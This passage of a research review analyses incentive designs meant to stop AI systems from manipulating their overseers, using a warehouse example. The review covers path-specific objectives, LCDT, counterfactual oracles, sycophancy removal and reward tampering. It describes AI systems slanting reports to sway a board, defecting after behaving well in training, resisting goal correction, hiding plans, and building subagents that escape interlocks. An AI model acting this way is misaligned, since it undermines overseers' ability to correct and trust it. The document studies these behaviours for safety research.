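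*Consequence-invariant training* requires that nothing in the training process favour one version of the predictor over another because of the actual or expected effects of people using its answers. Suppose the warehouse's engineers have two versions of a program that forecasts the board's decisions. They cannot choose a version because its forecasts led to more output. They also cannot choose it because its published forecasts came true more often, since a forecast that sways the board can make itself come true. They can still add the board's later decisions to the data for a new training run, as ordinary observations.

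The formal version considers every relabelling of future events that leaves the past and all prior probabilities unchanged, such as swapping heads and tails for a fair, untossed coin. Training must be exactly as likely to turn predictor Q into predictor Q′ as to turn the relabelled Q into the relabelled Q′. A training process that favoured predictors for bringing about heads would fail because it would treat heads and tails differently.

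Bengio and colleagues give an example in which a number moves up or down by 1 at each step, and published forecasts change the odds. A predictor with this symmetry cannot steer the number towards 5 from both sides, because the mirror image of that behaviour steers it towards −5. It could still steer the number towards 0, which is its own mirror image. They require the symmetry only of the training process, since a real predictor will make lopsided errors.

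Unlike a path-specific objective, this approach does not require anyone to specify the overseers. The requirement cuts every path from the predictor's published answers back to its training, whether the path runs through the board, the shift supervisors or the internal mail. But the developers get only a predictor, not a system that can run a warehouse. If they build such a system around the predictor, the safety argument does not cover that system, which may again have an incentive to influence the board.

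### Forecasts that change what they forecast

Readers can still change the outcome by acting on the predictor's answers. Suppose a company has a 10 per cent chance of bankruptcy if nobody publishes a forecast, and publishing a forecast of q changes that chance to 0.1 + 0.8q. A forecast of 10 per cent would be too low, because publishing it would raise the chance to 18 per cent. The only forecast that would remain correct is 50 per cent. A system trained on the accuracy of its published forecasts could settle on that forecast, which would be perfectly accurate but would make bankruptcy five times as likely as publishing nothing.

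One solution is to ask the system what would happen if nobody read its answer. Uesato and colleagues describe an earlier design that does this, the *counterfactual oracle* of Stuart Armstrong and Xavier O'Rourke, which never learns from an answer that its human supervisor has seen. The oracle is therefore not rewarded for changing the outcome by influencing its reader, and it forecasts 10 per cent. It has no incentive to manipulate anyone, but its forecast is for a world in which nobody reads it, so readers who want to know what will happen after they have read it need a different forecast.

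Bengio and colleagues want their predictor to treat publication as an intervention, like the do-operation, and estimate the chance of bankruptcy both if a given forecast appears and if none does. A separate program then looks for a forecast that stays correct after publication, and if there are several, it can choose the safest. It withholds the answer if publication would raise the log-odds of a specified harm too much compared with silence. If publication raised the chance of bankruptcy from 10 to 50 per cent, the log-odds would rise by about 2.2, so a program with a threshold of 1 would publish nothing. The program does take consequences into account, but by rules that people can inspect.

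### The safety bound

That check relies on the predictor's own estimates of harm, so a predictor that underestimated harm in the right places could get dangerous answers past it. Bengio and colleagues call a predictor dangerous if using it with the check in place would raise the log-odds of the specified harm above a chosen limit, compared with never answering. They prove that, at any point in training,

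P(the predictor is dangerous) ≤ C × R

Suppose randomly initialized predictors are grouped by how far their answers are from the ideal ones. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group, and C is the most by which training can multiply that share within a group. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million.

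The bound follows from its assumptions in a few lines. C must be finite, and the bound is useful only if C × R is small. Consequence-invariant training gives a reason to expect a small C, because it never rewards a predictor for causing harm, but it does not prove that C is small. Bengio and colleagues expect R to be tiny because serious harm would require many coordinated errors. In their example, a chatbot harms 100 users over 100 critical turns each, and the predictor has to misjudge every turn. If 1 per cent of predictors made any given error and the errors were independent, the share making all 10,000 would be 10 to the power of −20,000.

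They say the theorem does not assume independence, and the figure should not reassure anyone much. Errors in a neural network often have a common source. A predictor that wrongly treated gradual persuasion as harmless could misjudge all 10,000 turns because of that one error. R would then depend on how common the error is among predictors of similar accuracy, and nobody has measured that. Researchers could show that R is too large by finding dangerous predictors, but failing to find any would not show that R is small.

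Bengio and colleagues note that their bound does not cover errors from too little data, misuse of accurate predictions, or interactions between predictors. It also does not show that the ideal predictor would identify the relevant dangers. They have not built the full system, and they admit that it is hard to tell from a predictor's behaviour whether its training met the requirement.

### Removing pressure from a language model's answer

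After training, developers can also try to undo the effects of rewarding influence. A chatbot that has learned to please its users may abandon a correct answer when a user insists that it is wrong. In *Resist and Update*, Yang and Yeung (2026) try to remove the effect of the user's insistence on the answer while preserving the effect of real evidence.

The method runs the model twice. The first run removes the pressure from the prompt but keeps all the evidence. The second run uses the real prompt, but replaces some of the model's activations with those from the first run, in the late layers where its answer becomes fixed. The first run plays the same role as the counterfactual overseer state, except that the counterfactual is about the model rather than the overseers.

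To measure both goals, Yang and Yeung built a set of problems with known correct probabilities. The same disagreement from a user counts as evidence if the problem describes the user as reliable, and as pressure if it does not. The results for a model with 7 billion parameters, Qwen2.5-7B, were:

| Method | Keeps its answer under pressure | Updates on evidence |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 0.28 | 0.88 |
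| Pushing activations in one fixed direction | 0.53 | 0.57 |
| Further training to resist pressure only | 1.00 | 0.01 |
| Two runs | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| One run, with a trained approximation | 0.73 | 0.97 |

The method partly guarantees the perfect score, because copying enough activations from the first run also copies its answer. Yang and Yeung call the score an upper bound. When they copied only a small component of the activations, the scores were 0.88 and 0.90. The version with one run is closer to what a developer could deploy, but its scores come from only 50 cases.

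The model in the third row learned never to change its answer, which is a risk of training systems to ignore pressure. A warehouse system with similar training might ignore a board member who had found a real fault, as well as one who was merely insistent.

Yang and Yeung also tested three models on existing multiple-choice questions. Under pressure, the models changed their answers 58 to 90 per cent of the time, and the method with two runs prevented every such change. When a model was wrong and received a reliable correction while the user pushed a different wrong answer, the method raised the model's rate of accepting the correction from 0.62 to 0.84, from 0.57 to 0.68 and from 0.73 to 0.87. All the models were small, with at most 8 billion parameters.

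Someone also has to write the version of the prompt without the pressure, which is easy if the pressure is a separate sentence they can delete. It is much harder when the same words carry both evidence and pressure, as in a slanted report that mentions only true incidents.

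## What the agent gives up in usefulness

A path-specific objective excludes any effect on the score that passes through the overseers, so the system gains as little from convincing them with good evidence as from pressuring or misleading them.

### The safety barriers

Suppose the warehouse system has a third option. It can install barriers between the robots and the staff, using 4 units of output, and describe them in a plain report. The barriers make the higher speed much safer, so the board rightly loosens the limit with probability 0.9. The ordinary score is 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 16 − 4 = 11.4. The path-specific score uses how the board would respond to a plain report if there were no barriers, so it is 10.6 − 4 = 6.6.

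| Option | Ordinary score | Path-specific score |
|---|---|---|
| Plain report | 10.6 | 10.6 |
| Slanted report | 12.6 | 9.6 |
| Barriers and a plain report | 11.4 | 6.6 |

An ordinary maximiser slants the report, and would build the barriers only if something stopped it from slanting. The path-specific system neither slants the report nor builds the barriers. It ranks the barriers below the slanted report because they use up more output and it ignores the board's reaction in both cases. An honest operator would build the barriers, gain 0.8 units on average and probably prevent some injuries.

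Changing the default action doesn't help. If the designers make building the barriers the default, the recorded board loosens the limit with probability 0.9. A plain report without barriers then scores 15.4, and building the barriers scores 11.4. The system skips the barriers but still plans for the limit that building them would have led to. The designers could instead add injuries to U, and the system would build the barriers if U counted the injuries they prevent as more than 4 units. But then the designers would have to decide how much injuries count, which they had left to the board.

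Farquhar and colleagues (2022) say that their agent's low return in the ice cream game is not a mistake, because the reward leaves out some of what people care about. That is a good reason to give up the gain from slanting, but not to give up the barriers, which the designers would want in every respect.

How much usefulness a system loses depends on how much of its job is to change people. The simulated recommender lost little accuracy, but a tutor or therapy chatbot could lose more because its purpose is to change people. One objective that Carroll and colleagues (2024) compared requires the AI to let people's preferences develop exactly as they would without it. In most of their examples, the only optimal policy under this rule was to do nothing.

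### Corrections, reputation and outdated plans

Suppose the board misreads a brake test and believes that the robots need 8 metres to stop, when they need 5. An ordinary maximiser would correct the mistake, because the board might then loosen the limit, but it would not correct a mistake in the other direction. A path-specific system has no reason to correct either mistake, just as it has no reason to correct the misprint in its own report. Compared with an ordinary system, the board loses only the corrections that happened to serve the system's objective. Carey and Everitt similarly have to assume that an indifferent system leaves people well enough informed to know when to stop it.

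The objective also removes one good reason for honesty, the risk of losing the board's trust. Suppose that leaving the near misses out of the report saves 0.1 units, but one time in ten the board finds out and stops the fleet for the month. The ordinary score of the shortened report is 0.9 × 10.7, or about 9.6, so an ordinary system lists the near misses and gets 10.6. The path-specific score uses the recorded board, which has read the full report and does not stop the fleet. The shortened report therefore scores 10.7, and the system sends it.

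Carroll and colleagues give an example with the same structure. Clickbait gets a recommender more engagement today but disillusions its users, so a recommender that plans far enough ahead avoids it. A recommender that judges its recommendations by the preferences users would have had without the recommender can still gain from clickbait, because in that hypothetical case the users never become disillusioned.

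The system also plans badly when it changes the board for the better. Any baseline leaves out changes caused by the system's present action, and a frozen baseline also leaves out changes that the board makes for its own reasons. Suppose an insurer pays slightly more than the barriers cost, so the system builds them for the payment. The same week, it has to choose between the slow and fast routes from the earlier example. The real board will now loosen the limit with probability 0.9, but the system calculates with 0.1 and chooses slow routes. These move 11.8 units on average, while fast routes would have moved 15.0.

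### An agent that cannot influence anyone

The agent loses the most usefulness when it ignores effects that flow through anyone, not just its overseers. *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory* (Shimi and Hubinger, 2021) proposes such a design. Causal decision theory (CDT) chooses the action with the best expected causal consequences. LCDT, or "lonely" CDT, does the same after cutting the last link in every path from the agent's decision to any other decision, including the agent's own later ones. The agent therefore assumes that everyone responds to a fixed prior over what it might do, whatever it actually does.

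If that prior gives the plain and the slanted report equal chances, the agent calculates a 0.35 probability that the board loosens the limit. The plain report then scores 12.1 and the slanted one 11.1. This much is equivalent to a path-specific objective with an unusual baseline, but an LCDT system also makes the same assumption about the site manager, the clerks, the drivers and its own decisions next month.

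Shimi and Hubinger wanted to rule out deception, and found it too hard to define exactly. They therefore looked for a broader property that excludes deception along with some harmless behaviour. They compared decision theories on a set of small problems, including these:

| Problem | CDT | LCDT |
|---|---|---|
| Match a person who picks one of two actions three times in four | Picks the likelier action | Picks the likelier action |
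| Match people over many rounds, where failing every early round makes the last person copy the agent | Fails the early rounds on purpose | Tries to match in every round |
| Behave well in training in order to misbehave later | Sometimes does | Never does |
| Choose the action that a person will approve of | Chooses it | Has no preference |

In the third problem, the agent cannot tell whether it is in training or in use. If it defects in training, it earns 1 and the game ends. If it cooperates in training, it moves on to use, where defecting earns 4. With one stage of each kind, an agent that defects with probability p expects p + 4p(1 − p), which is highest at p = 5/8. (The post gives one third, which is the answer to an older puzzle with different payoffs.) Shimi and Hubinger want the agent to defect every time, so that its designers catch it in training. An LCDT agent does, because it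 assumes that its actions cannot affect the overseer in training. It therefore considers only the stage in use, where defecting earns 4.

As the last row shows, an LCDT agent has no reason to tell a person the right answer, even when it has that answer. Shimi and Hubinger admit that it couldn't even ask someone to open a door.

They think an LCDT agent could be useful as a simulator. Their main example is HCH, an imagined arrangement in which a person answers questions with help from simulated copies of themselves, who can consult further copies. A system whose only goal is to give the answer HCH would give doesn't need to influence anybody. An ordinary predictor might choose answers that make its later questions easier, but an LCDT agent has no reason to. If the people it simulates are deceptive, its answers may be deceptive too, but the simulator adds no deception of its own.

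### The burnt kite

Joe Collman, commenting on the post, doubted that such an agent could reason sensibly about the world. Suppose it can either remark on the weather or burn a kite that someone is flying, and its prior probability of burning the kite is 10 per cent. When it considers burning the kite, it must still assume that the person will probably go on flying it. Collman objected that the agent could be 99 per cent sure that the kite is gone and yet 80 per cent sure that its owner is still flying it. Holtman replied that the model would still produce a score for every action, but he described a strange world in which the person mimes flying a kite, perhaps holding a string attached to nothing.

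Hubinger accepted the incoherence, because it arises only when the agent decides and doesn't affect what it learns. Collman then objected that an LCDT agent would accept any amount of harm to other agents as a side effect of a tiny gain elsewhere. It might also delete itself to free disk space, since it assumes that its future self will act the same either way. Hubinger answered that LCDT is meant to produce an agent that never deceives, and that designers would see such faults in training and correct them.

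That reply works for faults that show up in training, but the designers must still find an agent that does something useful. Simulating HCH may not give them one. A good simulation probably has parts that count as agents, and the LCDT agent would assume that its adjustments to the simulation cannot have effects through those parts, so it would misjudge most of the adjustments it considered. Hubinger called this a real concern. He hoped the agent could simulate people without creating agents inside itself, but granted that this might be impossible to do efficiently. Collman thought LCDT probably removes the incentives it targets but is too broken to be useful.

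In *A positive case for how we might succeed at prosaic AI*, Hubinger later called LCDT a proof of concept and doubted that a final solution would look much like it, partly because somebody has to specify what an agent is. That seems fair. The warehouse system has a milder form of the kite problem, since it plans as if the floor will have barriers but the board will never have heard of them. Its calculation still makes sense because the designers cut only the causal arrows leading into the board and left the rest of the world connected.

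### When a person gives the reward

Holtman raised a further problem, which also applies to narrower cuts. If a person in the agent's environment provides the reward, an LCDT agent assumes that nothing it does can change the reward, so it scores every policy the same and might as well act at random. If a sensor provides the reward instead, LCDT may perform very well, and the agent loses some or all of its reason to manipulate bystanders.

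The warehouse system can work under a path-specific objective because scanners count the goods. If the board instead graded each month's work out of ten, and the board were in H, the system would receive the recorded grade whether it moved the goods or parked every robot. The second signalling game of Sahbane and colleagues has this structure, and the agent in it learned nothing. The method therefore needs a score that the system can raise without going through the protected people.

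### Cutting only the path to the limit

One remedy is for the designers to record only the limit and leave the rest of the board free to respond, so that the system still has a reason to ask for repairs and answer questions.

Suppose the board also decides whether the warehouse gets a second loading bay, which is worth 3 units. It approves the bay with probability 0.2 after a plain report and 0.7 after a slanted one. With only the limit recorded, the plain report scores 10.6 + 0.6 = 11.2 and the slanted one 9.6 + 2.1 = 11.7. The system therefore slants the report to get the bay, which also leads the real board to loosen the limit, because both decisions depend on the same beliefs. Those beliefs are also a recanting witness, so no experiment could measure the effect the designers want to count. The barriers still score at most 9.6, so under the narrow cut the system manipulates the board again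 and still has no reason to choose the barriers, which were the honest improvement.

Ordinary communication can also shift influence slowly, even if no message is misleading. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (Oberman, 2026) models an adviser that can only talk. The person follows its advice in some share of what they do and otherwise acts as they would have without it. The adviser's reward in each round is the person's approval, which rises as they rely on it more. It can give the most helpful answer or a slightly less helpful one that builds reliance.

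In Oberman's numerical example, building reliance loses 0.1 of approval now and adds at most 0.01 in every later round, with each round counting 95 per cent as much as the one before. When the person starts with no reliance, the first message that builds it gains about 0.097 in later approval over a session of 15 rounds, and about 0.102 over 16. The best adviser therefore never builds reliance in sessions of 15 rounds, but does in sessions of 16. If the relationship had no end and reliance never faded, the adviser would keep building it for 64 rounds, until the person followed its advice about 47 per cent of the time. A warehouse system that depended on the board's goodwill for repairs and loading bays would be in a similar position. If the board read one report a month, it would reach the sixteenth in the second year.

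The numbers are illustrative, and Oberman calls the equation for reliance a caricature. But the example shows why a check of single messages at launch could pass a system that later gains a lot of influence. Oberman finds that an enforced cap on reliance limits how much control the person can lose from then on, and that resetting the relationship often enough removes the reason to build reliance. However, the cap also limits helpful influence, and the reset loses useful continuity. The model leaves out people who use what they hear to make a better plan of their own, so it can't be used to estimate how much good advice would be lost under either measure.

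### Paying the system to inform

The designers could keep the wide cut and reward good reporting separately. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* gives truthfulness its own utility, ranked above the task. The system gets +1 if every sentence it says is true and −1 otherwise. A system that says nothing also gets +1, and so does one that sends a slanted report containing only real incidents. The rule would stop lies, but it gives the system no reason to volunteer a warning.

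Rewarding the system for each near miss in the report would give it an incentive to have near misses. Rewarding it for the share of logged near misses that the report includes avoids this. A reward of 0.2 units for a complete list would outweigh the 0.1 units it takes to write, and the score wouldn't depend on the board's reaction. But the system would have no incentive to make the list readable.

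To reward understanding, the designers could test the board after each report. *Teaching to Learn* (2020), which models an AI that teaches people to choose statistical models, warns that rewarding the teacher only for the learner's final choice could be manipulative. It adds a separate goal, that learners can choose well without help. A test for the board could likewise ask about new cases. But whoever writes the answer key has to know what the board ought to believe. The test also restores the path from the report through the board to the score. If the key overstated how quickly the robots can stop, the system would raise its score by convincing the board of the error.

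*Alignment of Language Agents* (2021) suggests that someone other than the person a system talks to could evaluate its language. The auditor suggested for MONA could fill this role, with the same limits, but neither the auditor nor the test would get the barriers built.

### Leaving persuasion to others

The remaining option is to let someone else make the case to the board. The warehouse's staff can work out that the barriers raise the chance of a loose limit by 0.8, for an expected gain of 4.8 units at a cost of 4, and propose them. The staff also have a reason to slant their case, but the board can question them and hold them responsible. Using a second AI system that is rewarded when the board loosens the limit would recreate the original problem.

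Even with honest staff, the first system may obstruct the proposal. If the staff belong to S, the system's score includes the 4 units that the barriers use up but leaves out the 4.8 that the board's decision would bring. It therefore gains by talking the staff out of the barriers, and would give up almost 4 units of output to do it. The designers can prevent this by moving the staff into H along with the board. The system then has no reason to obstruct the proposal, but it also has no reason to give the staff accurate figures for it, so they would have to get them from the fleet's logs.

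## Whether the agent keeps the objective over time

A system that runs a warehouse for years will make thousands of decisions, and it may rewrite its own software or help build its replacement. A path-specific objective removes the system's incentive to influence the board in each individual decision, but the definition does not ensure that the system, its later versions or its successors will keep using that objective.

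### Each month starts from the board as it is

Farquhar and colleagues' three baselines all start from the overseers' current state. If a misprint in January's report leads the board to loosen the limit, February's default run starts from the loosened limit, and the system keeps the benefit of the accident, as the ice cream agent did. It still has no incentive to influence the board, because every option it considers in February starts from the same limit.

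Such changes can add up. When a slanted report is quicker to write, the system sends one every month. If boards never tighten a loosened limit, the limit is loose after two slanted reports with probability 1 − 0.4² = 0.84, compared with 1 − 0.9² = 0.19 after two plain ones. Each month's score excludes that month's influence on the board but starts from a board already changed by earlier reports. Designers could prevent this by keeping January's default run all year, but the system would then plan for a board that is increasingly unlike the real one.

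### Binding the later self

Because the baseline changes, January's system and February's system can disagree. Suppose January's report determines February's limit, and February's system sees the limit before it sets the routes. As before, under a strict limit, slow routes move 10 units and fast routes move 6. Under a loose limit, slow routes move 12 and fast routes move 16. The slanted report is quicker and adds 1 unit. January's system can also lock February's routes to slow.

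January's score for these options depends on whether the simulated later self sees the recorded board, which has read a plain report, or the real board, which has read whatever the system sent. In both cases, the score counts output under the recorded limit.

| January's choice | Later self sees the recorded board | Later self sees the real board |
|---|---|---|
| Plain report | 10.6 | 10.6 |
| Slanted report | 11.6 | 9.6 |
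| Plain report, routes locked to slow | 10.2 | 10.2 |
| Slanted report, routes locked to slow | 11.2 | 11.2 |

If the later self sees the recorded board, it already acts as the January system's objective requires, so the lock has no benefit and can only interfere. If it sees the real board, the slanted report lowers January's score by 2 on average. Half of all boards loosen the limit only after a slanted report, and the later self then chooses fast routes. January's score evaluates those routes under a strict limit, where they move 4 units fewer than slow ones.

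The slanted report scores 11.2 with the lock, more than any option without the lock. January's system would give up as much as 0.6 units to get the lock, although the lock reduces real output by 2.4 units on average.

In the right-hand column, the system also regains an incentive to influence the board, because a path now runs from January's report through the real board to February's routes and then to the score. Without a lock, the system sends a plain report to keep the real board close to the recorded one. It would also hide the safety barriers from the board, because learning about them would change the board's mind.

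*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes the same choice for agents whose reward function can change. In its example, an agent is meant to gather diamonds, but its reward function favours rocks until the agent visits a user who corrects the function. An agent that anticipates how the correction would change its later behaviour avoids the user and gathers rocks. An agent that plans as if it will always pursue its current reward function has no reason to avoid the user, so it gets the correction and gathers diamonds.

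Farquhar and colleagues' formal definition produces the results in the left-hand column, because cutting the arrows into the board means the simulated later self sees only the recorded board. Designers could still get the results in the right-hand column by accident. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* cites analyses suggesting that Q-learning, a common training method, may naturally ignore such changes, while some variants of SARSA, another method, may anticipate them.

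*Why is the impact penalty time-inconsistent?* examines a similar conflict in impact measures and attributes it to penalties that involve optimising over the agent's own possible policies, not to resetting the baseline. In the warehouse, resetting does cause the conflict, because the January and February systems score the same routes under different limits.

### Choosing a successor

Suppose the system can hand February's report to a new program. One candidate has the path-specific objective and will send a plain report. The other maximises real output and will slant the report, which uses up 1 unit, as in the original example.

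| Successor | Real expected output | Score with every arrow into the board cut | Score with only the system's own arrows cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path-specific | 10.6 | 10.6 | 10.6 |
| Output-maximising | 12.6 | 9.6 | 12.6 |

With every arrow cut, the system prefers the path-specific successor, but only because the manipulative one wastes a unit on persuasion. If persuasion used up nothing, the system would be indifferent between them. If the path-specific successor took more than 1 extra unit to build, perhaps because it needs a model of the board, the system would choose the manipulative one, much as the shutdown-indifferent system picked conveyor belts nobody could stop. The last column shows a worse mistake, in which the designers cut only the arrows from the system's own actions and the system gains by delegating the manipulation.

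Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, studied when an agent that can rewrite itself will do so. They compared three kinds of agent:

| Agent | Judges the future by | Expects its later actions to follow | Attitude to changing itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | its future goal | either policy | seeks changes that make its goal easy |
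| Ignorant | its present goal | its present policy | indifferent |
| Realistic | its present goal | its changed policy | avoids harmful changes |

In their example, a chess program finds a bug that lets it replace its goal with one that every outcome satisfies perfectly. The hedonistic program makes the change, but the realistic one doesn't, because it predicts that it would play badly afterward. The ignorant one predicts that it would play the same games whether or not it changed its goal, so it may or may not make the change.

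The proof for the realistic agent starts with a change that would lead its later self to choose a worse action, as judged by its present goal, after some possible observation. Every observation has some chance of occurring in the agent's model, so the change lowers the expected score and an optimal agent rejects it. The proof assumes that the agent knows what each change would do and that its goal refers only to events in the world, not to the changes themselves.

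An ignorant path-specific system has no reason to protect its objective. A realistic one has a reason to protect January's version if it predicts that its later self will respond to the real board. That version would favor a successor that keeps planning for the board recorded in January and never resets the baseline, which is another form of the lock. Neither kind of system has a reason to keep the objective its designers wrote.

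Strong persistence would also have a drawback. Everitt and colleagues point out that a realistic agent resists its designers' attempts to correct a badly specified goal. If the warehouse's designers discovered that they should have put the site manager in H, a system that protected its objective would try to stop them from making the change.

Impact measures are especially vulnerable to an agent that builds another machine. According to *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures*, a subagent completely undermines any impact measure whose baseline is what would have happened had the agent skipped only its latest action. A path-specific objective with all the arrows cut gives the system no reason to build a machine that persuades the board. But once such a machine exists, next month's default run includes its influence, and the system gets no credit for protecting the board by switching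 it off.

### Planning in a world that differs from the real one

*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (Holtman, 2021) separates what a system learns from how it plans. The system learns about the world it acts in, called the *learning world*. Its designers specify how to turn what it has learned into a *planning world* that deliberately differs from the real one. The system finds the best action in the planning world and performs it in the real one.

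In one design, people can change the system's reward function through a terminal. The system can make 10 paperclips, or it can type in a new reward function that gives an astronomical reward for anything. With an accurate planning world, it types in the new function. Holtman's planning world instead scores every future step by the function that is on the terminal now, so typing in a new one gains nothing and loses 10 paperclips. The planning world is reset at each decision, so if people later change the function themselves, the next plan uses their version and their corrections take effect.

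Holtman reports simulations in which the agent plans using an altered world where people physically attack it because their terminal does not work. The agent's preparations for that fight carry over into the real world, where the terminal works and nobody is attacking.

Another design has safety interlocks, such as a stop button, that exist only in the real world. Pressing the button changes nothing in the planning world, so the system has no direct incentive to prevent it. Any subagent the system builds is also unlikely to have interlocks, because they would not help the system score well in the planning world. One interlock stops the system when its expected score in the planning world rises above a ceiling. That score includes what subagents would contribute, so the interlock may stop the system before it finishes building a powerful subagent. If the score passes the ceiling only after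 the subagent has started running, the interlock stops the main system and leaves the subagent running. Holtman describes the general problem of stopping subagents as unsolved.

A planner may also damage its own processor, because its objective mostly doesn't depend on what happens between the inputs and the outputs. Holtman suggests placing sensors around the processor and penalizing any intrusion they detect. If the planner could gain at most B by tampering, a penalty of 200B deters it even when it has a 99 per cent chance of escaping detection, because the expected penalty is still 2B. This protects the hardware the designers know about, but a planner that cannot improve its own processor may still build a second system elsewhere.

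### A falsehood or a preference about means

In the discussion under *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory*, one commenter argued that an agent able to build a causal model of the world would also realise that a link belonged wherever its designers had cut one. Another suspected that the design would fail once the agent's intelligence passed some threshold. Hubinger replied that the agent should know about the links but not care about them.

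The difference matters when evidence comes in. Suppose the designers had taught the warehouse system, as a fact, that its reports do not affect the board and that strict limits loosen 10 per cent of the time. It then sends slanted reports to 12 strict boards, and seven of them loosen the limit. This evidence favours the true figure of 60 per cent over the taught 10 per cent by about 4,900 to 1, so any competent learner would drop the belief.

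The path-specific procedure does not contain that belief. The same evidence improves the system's model of the board, but the scoring program still inserts the recorded board when it compares options. Evidence cannot refute this step, because the step is an instruction about which effects to count. Similarly, a judge can ignore the political consequences of a ruling without believing that there are none. *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) uses the term "effective disbelief" for methods that make an agent behave as if an event could never happen.

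Holtman responds similarly to the claim that a sufficiently intelligent system will recognise its interlocks as obstacles and remove them. The planner and the real-world system are different agents, and only the planner has the original reward function. Holtman shows that the real system is perfectly rational under another reward function, which gives it a point whenever it follows its policy. So rationality alone doesn't require the system to drop the design. But as Holtman acknowledges, the same construction makes *any* behaviour rational, so we can't use it to predict whether a particular system will keep the design.

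Hubinger answered the charge of falsehood, but his reply gives weaker assurance that the agent will keep using LCDT. He argued that an agent using LCDT will not stop using it, because it never expects a change to itself to make any difference. By the same reasoning, the agent has no motive to prevent such a change or to repair an accidental one.

The reply also assumes that nothing else in the system has a goal of its own. Suppose the system contains a scheduling program that aims for real output. Each plain report yields 2 fewer units of that output than a slanted one, so the path-specific objective would hinder the program, which would gain if the system stopped ignoring the board's reaction.

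### What a trained system may have learned

A neural network may have no separate scoring program to inspect. Training only makes some behaviour more likely, and several goals can produce the same behaviour in training.

Suppose the designers train the warehouse system in a simulator where the board always stays in its recorded state. A system that pursues a high path-specific score and one that pursues real output will both send plain reports there, because slanting a report uses up a unit and cannot change the limit. Their scores are identical, so training cannot favour one goal over the other. In the real warehouse, the system that pursues real output finds that slanting raises output from 10.6 to 12.6, and starts to slant its reports.

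The designers could instead train the system with boards that react, while still scoring it by the recorded board. The output-seeking system would then slant its reports and score 9.6 instead of 10.6, so training would discourage its goal. But the score drops only because slanting uses up one unit. If slanting used up nothing, training would not discourage the goal at all, because removing the reward for influence does not penalize a system that already seeks influence for some other reason.

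Krakovna and Kramar argued formally in 2023 that an agent which learns one of the goals compatible with its training is likely to avoid shutdown in a new situation. Clark notes that their argument assumes the agent acquires such a goal, and says it was still an open question in August 2026 whether the most advanced trained systems internally represent shutdown as undesirable. Clark adds that formal measures of goal-directedness can establish that an agent's behaviour fits a goal, but not that the goal is the agent's own. A warehouse system could therefore fit the path-specific objective throughout training and still have learned something else.

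Experiments from 2025 and 2026 give some evidence that a model's learned behaviour can differ from what the training signal was meant to teach. The loan model kept hiding nationality even in a run that rewarded mentioning it, Yang and Yeung's model learned to ignore evidence along with pressure, and Song and colleagues' programming system learned to hide its plans instead of dropping them. These are single cases, and none of the three systems had a path-specific objective. Sahbane and colleagues did train agents on a path-specific objective, and the agents learned the intended behaviour in their first game, but they had no chance to choose a successor or alter themselves.

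A more informative test would train a capable model on a path-specific objective, then give it a new task in which it can observe real output and slanting its reports takes few resources. A model that had adopted the objective would still send plain reports, while one that pursued output would begin to slant them. The test would be reliable only if the model could not detect that it was being tested.
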